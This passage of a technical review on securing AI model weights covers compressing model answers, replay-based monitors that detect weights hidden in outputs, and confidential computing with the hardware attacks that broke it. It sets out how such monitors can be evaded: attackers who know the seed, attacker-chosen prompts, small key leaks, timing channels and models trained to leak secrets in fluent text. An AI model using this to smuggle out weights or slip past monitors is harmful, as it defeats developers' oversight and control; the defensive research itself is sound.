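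These methods all return the exact original text. If the developer is willing to change the wording, it can save more by asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible. On competition mathematics, this gave a compression ratio of 0.039, compared with 0.073 for the original solutions. The ratio fell to 0.034 when the researchers generated ten rewrites and kept the one that compressed best. Accuracy stayed within a few percentage points, but the researchers checked only whether the final answer was correct, so the short version might be useless to a student who wanted the steps explained.

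Arithmetic coding requires both machines to compute exactly the same probabilities, and small rounding differences between chips can garble everything that follows. Extra bits can keep the machines in sync. In one test on transcripts of models questioning each other, this raised the compressed size to 0.75 bits per token, against a theoretical minimum of 0.45.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

The paper's most extreme method sends single bits instead of text. Anthropic's small model Haiku tries to solve a problem and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, such as whether a certain step is right. The larger model Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. A machine on the protected side can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so only the ten answers, or 10 bits, need to leave. A full answer from Opus averages between 164 and 1,083 tokens depending on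 the test, which gives compression ratios of about 0.0006 to 0.004.

Haiku recovered 23 to 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and a larger model had got right on the easier tests, and 7 to 38% on the harder ones. As a control, the researchers had Haiku answer its own questions without help from Opus.

| Test | Problems | Recovered with Opus's answers | Recovered with Haiku's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
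| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

Across all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 118 with help from Opus and about 107 in the control, where it worked alone, so the 10 bits accounted for roughly 11 problems. The 72% figure comes from a set of 12 problems. In 31% of the recoveries, Opus answered "yes" to every question and Haiku corrected itself anyway.

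The main experiment may overstate even this small advantage. The paper contradicts itself on whether Opus could see the correct answers during that experiment, which it could not do in real use. In a variant where Opus worked from its own solutions and another step could end the questioning early, the average recovery rate was 22.0% with Opus and 21.9% without. These averages include problems that Opus could not solve either.

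Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought small and inconsistent gains. Using Opus to write the questions helped more on some tests, raising recovery in programming from 37.9% to 51.5%. Haiku's questions therefore seem to be part of the problem. On programming tasks, they were often about input checks or code style when the bug was somewhere else. Yes-or-no answers are also a clumsy way to supply a fact that the small model lacks, such as the decimal digits of a square root.

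The method is not ready for customers. It leaves most of the hard problems unsolved, and the user may not know when it has failed. The researchers tested it only on tasks with checkable answers, but much of what people ask for is advice, writing or long pieces of work. The method also fails if the two copies of Haiku produce different questions. A developer could avoid this by sending the questions in over a one-way link, since the cap limits only outbound data.

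The paper nevertheless sketches a design in which the most capable model sends out only such answers, and a weaker model outside writes the text. This would allow an extremely low cap on outbound data from the servers holding the strongest model's weights. The design makes sense if theft of the weaker model would be much less dangerous, and if that model can learn enough from those few bits to justify the added effort.

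### Which side gains more

Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, gives a rough comparison at a realistic size. Suppose a data centre sends out 1 TB of answers a day at 2 bytes per token, the cap just fits that traffic, and a thief can use 5% of it. If the developer compresses the answers and lowers the cap to match, the theft takes this many days:

| Weights the thief sends | Uncompressed answers | Topic adapters (ratio 0.10) | Brief rewrites (ratio 0.039) |
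|---|---|---|---|
| As released, 1.56 TB | 31 | 344 | 853 |
| 1.15 bits per weight, 0.40 TB | 8 | 89 | 220 |
| 0.5 bits per weight, 0.18 TB | 3.5 | 39 | 96 |

The developer gains more from compression than the thief does. Topic adapters cut the traffic about 11-fold, while compressing the released file to 1.15 bits per weight cuts the data a thief must move about fourfold. If the weights were stored at 16 bits each, the thief's reduction would be 14-fold, which would roughly cancel out the developer's. The developer's exact compression also works on ordinary chatbot text today, whereas the thief's method has succeeded only on a very small model. But the thief needs only one repairable copy, while the developer has to compress every answer without annoying customers. Text compression also doesn't reduce traffic from images, speech or video.

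Compressing answers should also make hidden data easier to notice. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief can hide up to 5 bits in each word. Normal answers take about 1.9 bits per word after compression with topic adapters, if a token is three-quarters of a word. Stolen weights that are already compressed look random and cannot shrink much further, so answers hiding 5 bits of weights per word would compress to at least two and a half times the usual size. A thief could avoid this by hiding less in each answer, which would slow the theft.

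The thief's compression matters more for Greenblatt's strong version, in which a model's lifetime output is smaller than its weights. If a model sends out six tokens for each of its parameters, topic adapters reduce the answers to about 8.7 bits per parameter and brief rewrites reduce them to about 3.5. The rewrites would be smaller than a file stored at 4 bits per weight, but larger than one that a thief has compressed to 1.15 bits. Ten-bit answers would take up less than 0.4 bits per parameter, smaller than even the half-bit file, but the method that produces them is the only one that does not yet work reliably.

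## Experiments on detecting weights hidden in a model's answers

An upload cap has to let a model's answers through, so a developer can make hiding weights in them harder but not impossible. A model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 tokens. A thief free to send any token could hide about 17 bits of the weights in each one. If a token takes up 4 bytes of text, the thief could smuggle out a 1 TB model in about two days by sending 1 TB of answers a day. Since 2024, researchers have looked for ways to reduce the number of bits a thief can hide in each token by checking the answers.

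### Why filtering the text is not enough

The simplest filter blocks anything that is not text. Weights written out as tokens would pass it, although they would read as gibberish. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes detecting such answers by their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

A question has many fluent answers, and a thief can convey information by choosing among them. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem that, if ordinary cryptography works, someone can hide data in text so well that a practical filter flags it hardly more often than text with nothing hidden in it, though the hiding may take a lot of computing.

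Perplexity also depends on the task. A correct list of random numbers has far higher perplexity than a correct list of consecutive ones, so no single threshold suits both. Perplexity also measures average surprise, which is easy to imitate. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran a degraded copy of a model and adjusted how random its choices were until its average surprise matched the original's. A detector that relied on this average then did little better than chance.

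A perfect text filter would still limit how much a thief could hide, because answers that must look statistically normal can carry no more hidden information than normal answers contain. Karvonen and colleagues measured this at about 0.4 bits per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters.

### Replaying an answer with the same seed

Inference verification checks whether the server returned the particular answer it should have, not just a plausible one. This is possible because a server's random choices come from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same choices. Rinberg and colleagues' system works like this:

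1. The server commits to a seed before it writes the answer.
2. A tamper-proof log records the prompt, the answer, the seed, and the versions of the model and software.
3. A trusted machine picks logged answers at random and runs them through its own copy of the model.
4. At each position, the machine works out which token the seed prescribes and compares it with the token the server returned.
5. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

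The trusted machine reads the prompt and the returned answer in one pass instead of writing the answer again. It predicts each token from the actual tokens before it, so one mismatch doesn't spoil later comparisons. Reading text this way is typically three to five times as efficient as writing it. A server could in principle attach a mathematical proof that it ran the model correctly, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

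To find the prescribed token, the machine has to repeat the server's method of choosing. Many servers use the Gumbel-max rule. The model gives every token a score, the server adds random noise, and the token with the highest total wins:

total = score + T × noise, where noise = −ln(−ln u)

The seed determines a separate number u between 0 and 1 for each token. T is the temperature, which sets how random the answers are. With this kind of noise, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it.

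Suppose T is 1 and the model is completing "We spent the afternoon at the". To keep the example small, it has only three candidates:

| Token | Score | Probability | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beach | 2.00 | 55% | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| park | 1.50 | 33% | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| museum | 0.50 | 12% | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Given the seed, the word should be "park". A text filter would not flag "beach", which is more likely, but the replay would record a mismatch, with a gap of 0.30 between the two totals.

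Karvonen and colleagues call their measure of this gap Token-DiFR. They developed it mainly to catch faulty or dishonest companies that run models for others. It could identify a model running at 4-bit precision within 300 tokens. They also studied checks on a model's internal calculations, which need even fewer tokens but cannot detect hidden weights, because a server could choose any text and then produce correct internal calculations for that text.

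### Why honest servers produce mismatches

A single mismatch does not prove a fault or tampering, because honest servers do not always return the prescribed token. Their results can differ because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

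The order in which a server adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests it is handling at once. Answers can also vary in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, because other customers' requests can affect which parts are used. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, running the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off produced 80 different answers.

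These differences are usually tiny, so they mostly matter when two totals are almost tied. If the noise for "park" in the example had been 0.61, its total would have been 2.11, against 2.10 for "beach", and an error of 0.02 in the score for "beach" could have changed the winner. With the original gap of 0.30, the error would have to be more than ten times as large.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest servers returned the wrong token on four models. The rate was roughly 10 to 40% where the two highest totals were closest and below 0.1% where they were furthest apart. The table gives the overall rates for 250 honest answers from each model.

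| Model | Type | Tokens that mismatch | Answers with a mismatch | Mismatches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

An alarm triggered by every mismatch would therefore go off constantly. The two mixture-of-experts models had three to four times as many mismatches per token as the dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The researchers suspect that the mixture-of-experts design is partly responsible, but this can't be confirmed from only four models that also differ in other ways.

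Counting mismatched tokens alone is not very informative. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, honest set-ups matched the replay on 95 to 100% of tokens, depending on the model, chips and software. A server that used the wrong seed still matched on 76 to 85%, because at most positions only one token is at all likely.

Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove much of this variation if both machines use the same type of chip and the same programs. The trusted machine could then require an exact match, which would leave a thief almost no freedom in choosing tokens. Karvonen and colleagues expect real services to keep using a mix of chips and software, so their method tolerates small differences. A developer that runs both machines could probably get closer to exact matching than a customer checking someone else's service.

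### How much a thief can still hide

Rinberg and colleagues model the theft as a game. An attacker who fully controls the inference server receives a long random string, which stands for the weights, and tries to pass it to an accomplice through the model's answers. A warden inspects the answers. The attacker wins if the accomplice recovers the whole string and the warden raises no alarm. A good warden seldom raises an alarm over honest answers and keeps the attacker's chance of winning close to the chance of guessing the string.

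The researchers counted how many tokens the warden would accept at each position, rather than testing particular ways of hiding data. If the warden accepts only one token, the attacker cannot send anything there. Two acceptable tokens allow 1 bit, and eight allow 3 bits. Adding these up gives an upper limit on what can leak, whatever method the attacker uses. The limit is low because rounding left the choice open for only about 2% of tokens.

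The ceiling depends on several assumptions:

- The trusted machine runs honest code and does not leak data itself.
- The log is complete, and every outgoing answer corresponds to a request.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which answers the machine will check.
- The attacker cannot choose the seeds. Otherwise the choice of seed could itself carry information, and the answers would pass every check.
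- Nothing leaves by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

These conditions are hard to meet when someone has already taken over the inference servers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having a separate team run the trusted machine, or using software from before the break-in on it. The machine also holds another copy of the weights, which the developer has to guard. But it needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so its upload cap can be much tighter than the inference servers'.

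The experiment used 500 chat prompts and four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. The warden classed a token as safe if it was reasonably likely under the seed. It classed an unlikely token as suspicious if it ranked among the model's top choices (the top eight in the main result) and as dangerous if it ranked lower.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this left the thief less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, or about 0.085 of the original 17 bits per token. A theft that would have taken two days would take more than a year. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the defence only slightly.

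The 200-fold slowdown applies to ordinary prompts, but the game also lets the attacker write the prompts. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) tested six models and found slowdowns of 146- to 254-fold on ordinary prompts, but only 60- to 118-fold when the attacker chose the prompts.

Rinberg and colleagues give a false-alarm rate below 0.01% in their abstract. This is the share of honest tokens that their full rule calls dangerous, based on both the seed score and how the model ranked the token. It excludes tokens the rule calls merely suspicious, which can be up to 0.5%. The text also reports that about 0.1% of honest tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B were rated maximally suspicious, but that figure comes from the seed score alone.

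For a commercial service, a day's output of 1 TB contains about 250 billion tokens. If the developer checked every token, a rate of 0.01% could mean that up to 25 million honest tokens a day count as dangerous, too many to investigate individually. The researchers left it to developers to decide how to combine the results and when to act.

Checking only a sample reduces the work. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 will include at least one with 99% probability, however many answers the service sends. To include at least 100 with the same probability, the sample has to be about 12,500. Checking a sample afterwards cannot stop a theft that is over within hours, so a developer worried about fast thefts would have to hold back every answer until the trusted machine had checked and approved it, which would make customers wait.

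### Adding up evidence over many answers

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues addressed how to combine results. A patient thief may leave too little evidence in any one token or answer to justify an alarm, but the evidence can build up over many answers.

To calibrate itself, the monitor first uses 125 honest answers to set seven thresholds, starting at zero, for the gap between the two highest totals. It then uses another 125 to estimate how often an honest answer contains a mismatch at or above each threshold. Because 125 answers are a small sample, it uses a cautious upper limit on each rate.

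The monitor then keeps a running evidence score for each threshold. Each score starts at 1, and after every answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch at or above the threshold and 0 otherwise. q is the upper limit on the honest rate. The monitor chooses λ, the size of the bet, using only earlier answers, and sets it to zero unless mismatches have been more frequent than q.

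Suppose q is 10% and λ is 3. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 3.7, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.7. If 10% of answers have a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If an attacker raises the share to 40%, the average factor is 1.9, and the score typically reaches 200 after about 17 answers.

The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200. Another 0.5% covers the risk that the honest rates were estimated too low, so the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's lifetime is at most 1%. An alarm that tested each answer separately would eventually go off on honest traffic, no matter how strict it was.

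The researchers tested two kinds of attacker. One did not know the seed, so it could not tell which token the replay would expect. The other knew the seed, so it could also tell where honest mismatches were likely. For each setting, they built 1,000 streams of 250 answers by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 test answers.

| Model | Seed unknown: median answers before alarm | Seed known: bits hidden per token | Seed known: streams caught within 250 answers |
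|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.0069 / 0.0182 / 0.0357 | 0% / 45.9% / 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.0103 / 0.0258 / 0.0474 | 5.6% / 100% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.0096 / 0.0238 / 0.0464 | 0% / 0% / 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.0068 / 0.0165 / 0.0304 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

Attackers who did not know the seed hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the monitor caught every one of their streams. It never raised an alarm on honest traffic. Attackers who knew the seed were much harder to catch, especially on the two mixture-of-experts models, where mismatches were also frequent in honest traffic. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor missed these attackers at every rate tested, up to 0.0304 bits per token.

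Keeping the seed secret is therefore very valuable, but the server normally needs the seed to choose its tokens. A developer could move that choice to a separate, isolated component, or reveal the random numbers only after the server has committed itself. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that a seed stays secret once someone has taken over the server. Secrecy also conflicts with the original purpose of Token-DiFR. Karvonen and colleagues want customers to set the seed so that they can check a provider's work, but Rinberg and colleagues advise developers not to allow this.

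The tested accomplices needed the probabilities of the model's top candidate tokens as well as its answers. Some large providers do not offer these probabilities to customers. Withholding them would defeat the attacks as tested, but an accomplice could still recover data from the answers alone at a lower rate.

### What went wrong with the 2025 rule

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran Rinberg and colleagues' three-class rule on the same answers, raising an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. When the attackers did not know the seed, the rule caught no attack streams on any model. On honest traffic, it raised an alarm in 98.4% of streams for Llama-3.2-3B and in every stream for the other three models.

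The number of alarms on honest answers is about what a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would produce. The 250 honest answers contained about 52,000 to 112,000 tokens, depending on the model, so that rate would produce 5 to 11 dangerous tokens, and a single one was enough to raise an alarm. These tokens arise when the seed's noise favours a token that the model ranks low. If a rounding difference then changes which token is chosen, the honest token can look both unlikely under the seed and low in the model's ranking.

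The attackers' tokens were often inconsistent with the seed, but the rule classified them as suspicious rather than dangerous because the attackers always returned one of the model's top choices. Counting suspicious tokens as well would probably have exposed the attack, since it produced many of them.

The failure therefore concerns the rule of sounding the alarm at the first dangerous token, which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose because the 2025 work had not specified a rule. It does not refute the upper limit on how much a thief can hide, which also restricts suspicious tokens.

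### How long a theft at 0.03 bits per token takes

The next table applies these rates to a 1 TB model and a service that sends 1 TB of text a day, assuming that every answer carries hidden data and each token takes up 4 bytes.

| What the thief can get past | Bits per token | Hidden data per day | Days to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 17 | 531 GB | 2 |
| A perfect text filter (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 0.39 | 12 GB | 82 |
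| The 2025 rule's ceiling | 0.085 | 2.7 GB | 376 |
| The 2026 monitor, highest rate missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0.95 GB | about 1,050 |

The last figure is for the fastest theft that the researchers tried on that model, and a faster one may be possible. A thief who could use only 5% of the answers would need more than 50 years. If the service sends tokens as 2-byte numbers instead of text, 1 TB contains twice as many tokens, so each theft would take half as long. Compressing the weights first would also reduce the time in proportion. Even so, most models would be out of date long before such a theft finished.

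The test also covers only a tiny part of such a theft. In 250 answers at 0.0304 bits per token, the thief sends about 270 bytes. Sending the whole model would take more than 900 billion answers of the same length, giving the monitor far more chances to detect the theft. But more answers will not help the monitor if the attacker's mismatches stay below its limit for honest traffic, because the evidence then never grows.

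Developers could lower that limit by calibrating on more data. If 125 honest answers produce no mismatches at a given threshold, the monitor still has to allow for a mismatch rate of up to 5.6%. With 12,500 answers, that would fall to 0.06%. A large service sends 12,500 answers in minutes, so the misses on Qwen3-30B-A3B may be partly due to the small calibration sample.

Other conditions in the test favoured the defender. The server handled one request at a time, whereas a busy service handles many at once and would probably produce more honest mismatches, making hidden data harder to spot. Every answer in the attack streams also carried hidden data. A thief who mixed in honest answers would be harder to detect but would take longer to steal the weights.

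### What a replay does not catch

Small secrets can leak even at very low rates. Sending a 256-bit encryption key at 0.0304 bits per token takes about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 answers of the average length in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test. A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to decrypt them.

Data can also leave without affecting the tokens, for example through the timing of messages or in their technical headers. Later checks on recorded data cannot address these channels. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose removing them with a gateway between a data centre and the outside world. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would not cover answers that leave through a connection nobody has tapped.

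The 1% limit on false alarms holds only while traffic and software resemble those used for calibration. A new model, a different type of chip or a change in what customers ask can alter the rate of mismatches on an uncompromised server, and the developer may then have to recalibrate. It has to know that the server is uncompromised when it does this, because if an intruder is already hiding data, the monitor will treat the resulting mismatches as normal.

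Many services also speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. The trusted machine would need records of those decisions to repeat them. Some versions of speculative decoding accept any sufficiently likely token, which could let a thief hide more data in the answers. Karvonen et al. and Rinberg et al. both describe how to extend their methods to speculative decoding, but neither group tested this.

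A replay shows only whether the server ran the approved model correctly. If the model itself has learned to reveal information, the trusted machine will produce the same answer and the replay will detect no mismatch. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five open-weight models to leak secrets from their prompts in fluent, harmless-looking text. A developer would have to catch such behaviour by examining the model before approving it.

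## Confidential computing and the laboratory attacks on it

An upload cap or a check on the model's answers only limits how fast weights can leave a server that an intruder has taken over. Confidential computing is meant to keep the intruder from reading the weights at all, by confining the readable copy to a protected area of the hardware called an enclave.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

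The security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, worked out a design with Anthropic for running models this way. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the developer encrypts the weights once and can then keep the file in ordinary cloud storage. A server unlocks it in these steps:

1. As the server starts, its hardware takes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, including the program that will run the model. Changing a single byte of the program changes the fingerprint. Engineers call this a measured start-up.
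2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys inside the enclave. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the fingerprints and the public key.
4. A key service, a separate system that holds the key to the weights, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.
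5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and passes them over an encrypted link to the accelerator, the chip that does the model's calculations (often an NVIDIA GPU). The accelerator has to supply a signed attestation of its own before this link opens.

All these messages pass through the server's ordinary operating system, but an attacker who controls that system sees only encrypted data. If a cloud administrator alters the program so that it also writes the weights to disk, the program's fingerprint changes, the key service does not release the key, and the administrator has only an encrypted file. If the administrator leaves the program alone and tries to read its memory, the hardware blocks the attempt.

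The design covers a model only while it is answering users, not during training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that insecure backups could defeat it.

### Who can still break the protection

A server with NVIDIA GPUs relies on two chip makers, because Intel or AMD usually makes the main processor. Attestations depend on secret signing keys in genuine chips, so anyone who extracts one can sign false attestations. The makers also write the firmware, the low-level software that sets up the enclave. Parts of NVIDIA's firmware are proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to check.

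Whoever controls the key service can release the key to any program they like. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

- The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient. But a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted file, change one policy and decrypt it. The cloud company could also do this itself.
- A key service on the developer's own machine takes the cloud company out of the picture. The developer then has to build it securely, check attestations correctly and protect a connection over an outside network.
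- A key service inside the enclave never lets the key out. RAND effectively requires this for its two highest security levels, but it is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

Somebody also has to decide which programs go on the approved list. The program contains no secrets, so the developer, the cloud company and customers can all read its source code. But if someone has tampered with the computer that builds the program, the version that runs may differ from the code they read. One remedy is for several parties to build the program separately and check that they get identical files. Whoever maintains the list also has to remove old versions with known flaws. Otherwise an attacker can start one of them, get the key and exploit the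 flaw.

### What the accelerators encrypt, and the cost

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its H100 GPU, part of the Hopper generation. The H100 encrypts traffic to and from the main processor. It doesn't encrypt the weights in its own memory, but protects them with access controls. It also doesn't encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). This matters for large models, which have to run on several GPUs. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption from a mode for protecting several GPUs together in order to improve performance.

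The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink, but sources disagree about whether it also encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that it does, though its researchers couldn't yet test a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) says that the weights are still readable in memory on both generations, because encrypting them would slow down every calculation. Memory encryption would matter mainly against someone who can open the chip package and probe the memory inside. ksayid's study notes list such an attack as outside the scope of NVIDIA's protection.

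In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing reduces performance. They ran the same jobs on the same Intel server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and off.

| Job | Performance lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well-configured software | under 1% |
| One GPU, standard software as shipped | 35 to 39% |
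| Model with 229 billion parameters on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they report the high ones too. NVIDIA also found minimal overhead in its own test.

Confidential computing hardly slows the calculations themselves. The slowdown comes from communication, since every command to the GPU goes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, a step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. Bundling the commands into one brought the protected step down to 2.6 milliseconds. Bundling doesn't help with encrypted traffic between GPUs, which causes the entire slowdown in training.

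A developer that loses 3% needs about three extra servers for every hundred, a small expense for this much protection. The loss in training would lengthen a 90-day run to about 100 days. But large training runs use many machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

### What companies have deployed

Much of the hardware is already on the market. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* reported that Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s in confidential mode as a regular service. NVIDIA has since put Vera Rubin, which extends the protection to a whole rack of GPUs, into production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI.

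There is less public evidence that leading developers use confidential computing to guard their own weights. Anthropic announced its work with Pattern Labs as a research paper, and *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that it came without a deployable implementation. *OpenPcc* also says that Google's Private AI Compute is hard to verify because its code is closed and outsiders can't inspect the program.

The Canadian developer Cohere documents a product, Model Vault Encrypted, that runs models in a protected virtual machine and uses an Intel service to check attestations. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the goal is to keep customers' prompts and answers from everyone who runs the service, including Cohere. Protecting weights uses much the same hardware, but customers want to protect their own data. A system could keep prompts private while the developer's staff still have an unencrypted copy of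 the weights elsewhere.

NVIDIA also publishes a design for running a developer's secret model on a customer's premises. The developer keeps control of the weights and the customer of the data. The design depends heavily on the hardware, because the customer has the machine and can open it at any time.

In December 2025, the post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gave about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch clouds of this kind by mid-2027. It predicted that these clouds would improve the security of weights as well as privacy, because a thief would have to break the same protection that guards users' queries.

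### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken the main processors' protection several times since 2025 with interposers, small devices that sit between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | What failed | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | about $50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with older DDR4 memory | Out of scope |
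| WireTap (2025) | about $1,000 | Physical access to the memory connection | Secrecy of Intel SGX on DDR4, including attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on current DDR5 memory; NVIDIA's attestation | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | A brief visit and control of the server's software | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 | Out of scope |

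Intel's SGX shields a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others.

Two shared weaknesses come from a compromise in the design of server chips. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that an earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Intel gave up some of that strength to reach 1 TB. On current servers, the same data at the same memory address always looks the same when encrypted, which gives an observer clues about the data. The processor also has no way to check whether the data it reads is the latest version or an old one. WireTap and TEE.fail exploited the first weakness and DDRop the second. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026)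 describes waiting for new hardware with a fix as unrealistic.

Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

None of these demonstrations copied a large model's weights. The weights are mostly in the GPU's memory, which sits inside the chip package and has no slot for an interposer. TEE.fail forged the evidence on which the release of the key depends. The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign false attestations on any computer. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another machine as their own, and ran unprotected GPU jobs that appeared to be protected.

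If a key service accepted any genuine Intel processor, a thief could attack a server bought for the purpose, far from the developer's data centre, and use that server's attestation key to request the key to the weights. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted file and a way to reach the key service. A developer can make this much harder by accepting attestations only from a list of its own processors, so that the thief has to get at one of those machines. Chuang and colleagues mention this defence.

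A list of processors helps less against DDRop, because that attack forges an attestation on the machine where the attackers have installed the device. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started their own virtual machine on an Intel server and made it pass as a trusted one. If the developer had approved that server, its key service could have released the key to that virtual machine. The researchers also read the memory of another customer's protected machine, though only in TDX's default mode. A stronger mode prevents the memory reading but not the forgery. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the effect on AMD's system was more limited, and a simple software patch isn't possible.

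The chipmakers do not dispute these results. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are outside the protection it promises, and AMD says the same of SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). This position is reasonable for a company selling chips to data centres with guards and locked racks, but it is hard to reconcile with RAND's requirement that enclaves for the most dangerous models should resist physical attacks, or with the idea that a customer need not trust the cloud company.

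### Attacks through software alone

An interposer requires someone at the machine. Several recent attacks do not, and all of those described here broke AMD's SEV-SNP:

- StackWarp, from January 2026, let an administrator of the host server run code inside a protected virtual machine. It affected five generations of processors. AMD rated it as medium severity and had issued most of the fixes in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).
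- Fabricked, from April, needed control of the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's own design treats as untrusted. It gave the host full access to protected memory and could forge attestations, and it worked every time. AMD has issued firmware updates.
- In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described how researchers extracted the root secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.
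- Mior and Skyfall let a malicious host read data inside protected machines. Mior can also change that data and fake an attestation, as Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, reports.

This list doesn't show that Intel's system is safer, since researchers may have looked harder at AMD's. Intel's system has its own problems with side channels, which are signals such as timing that reveal something about a program without giving access to its data. *TDXRay* (2026), which analyses these side channels, notes that they are not among the attacks most deployments are designed to resist.

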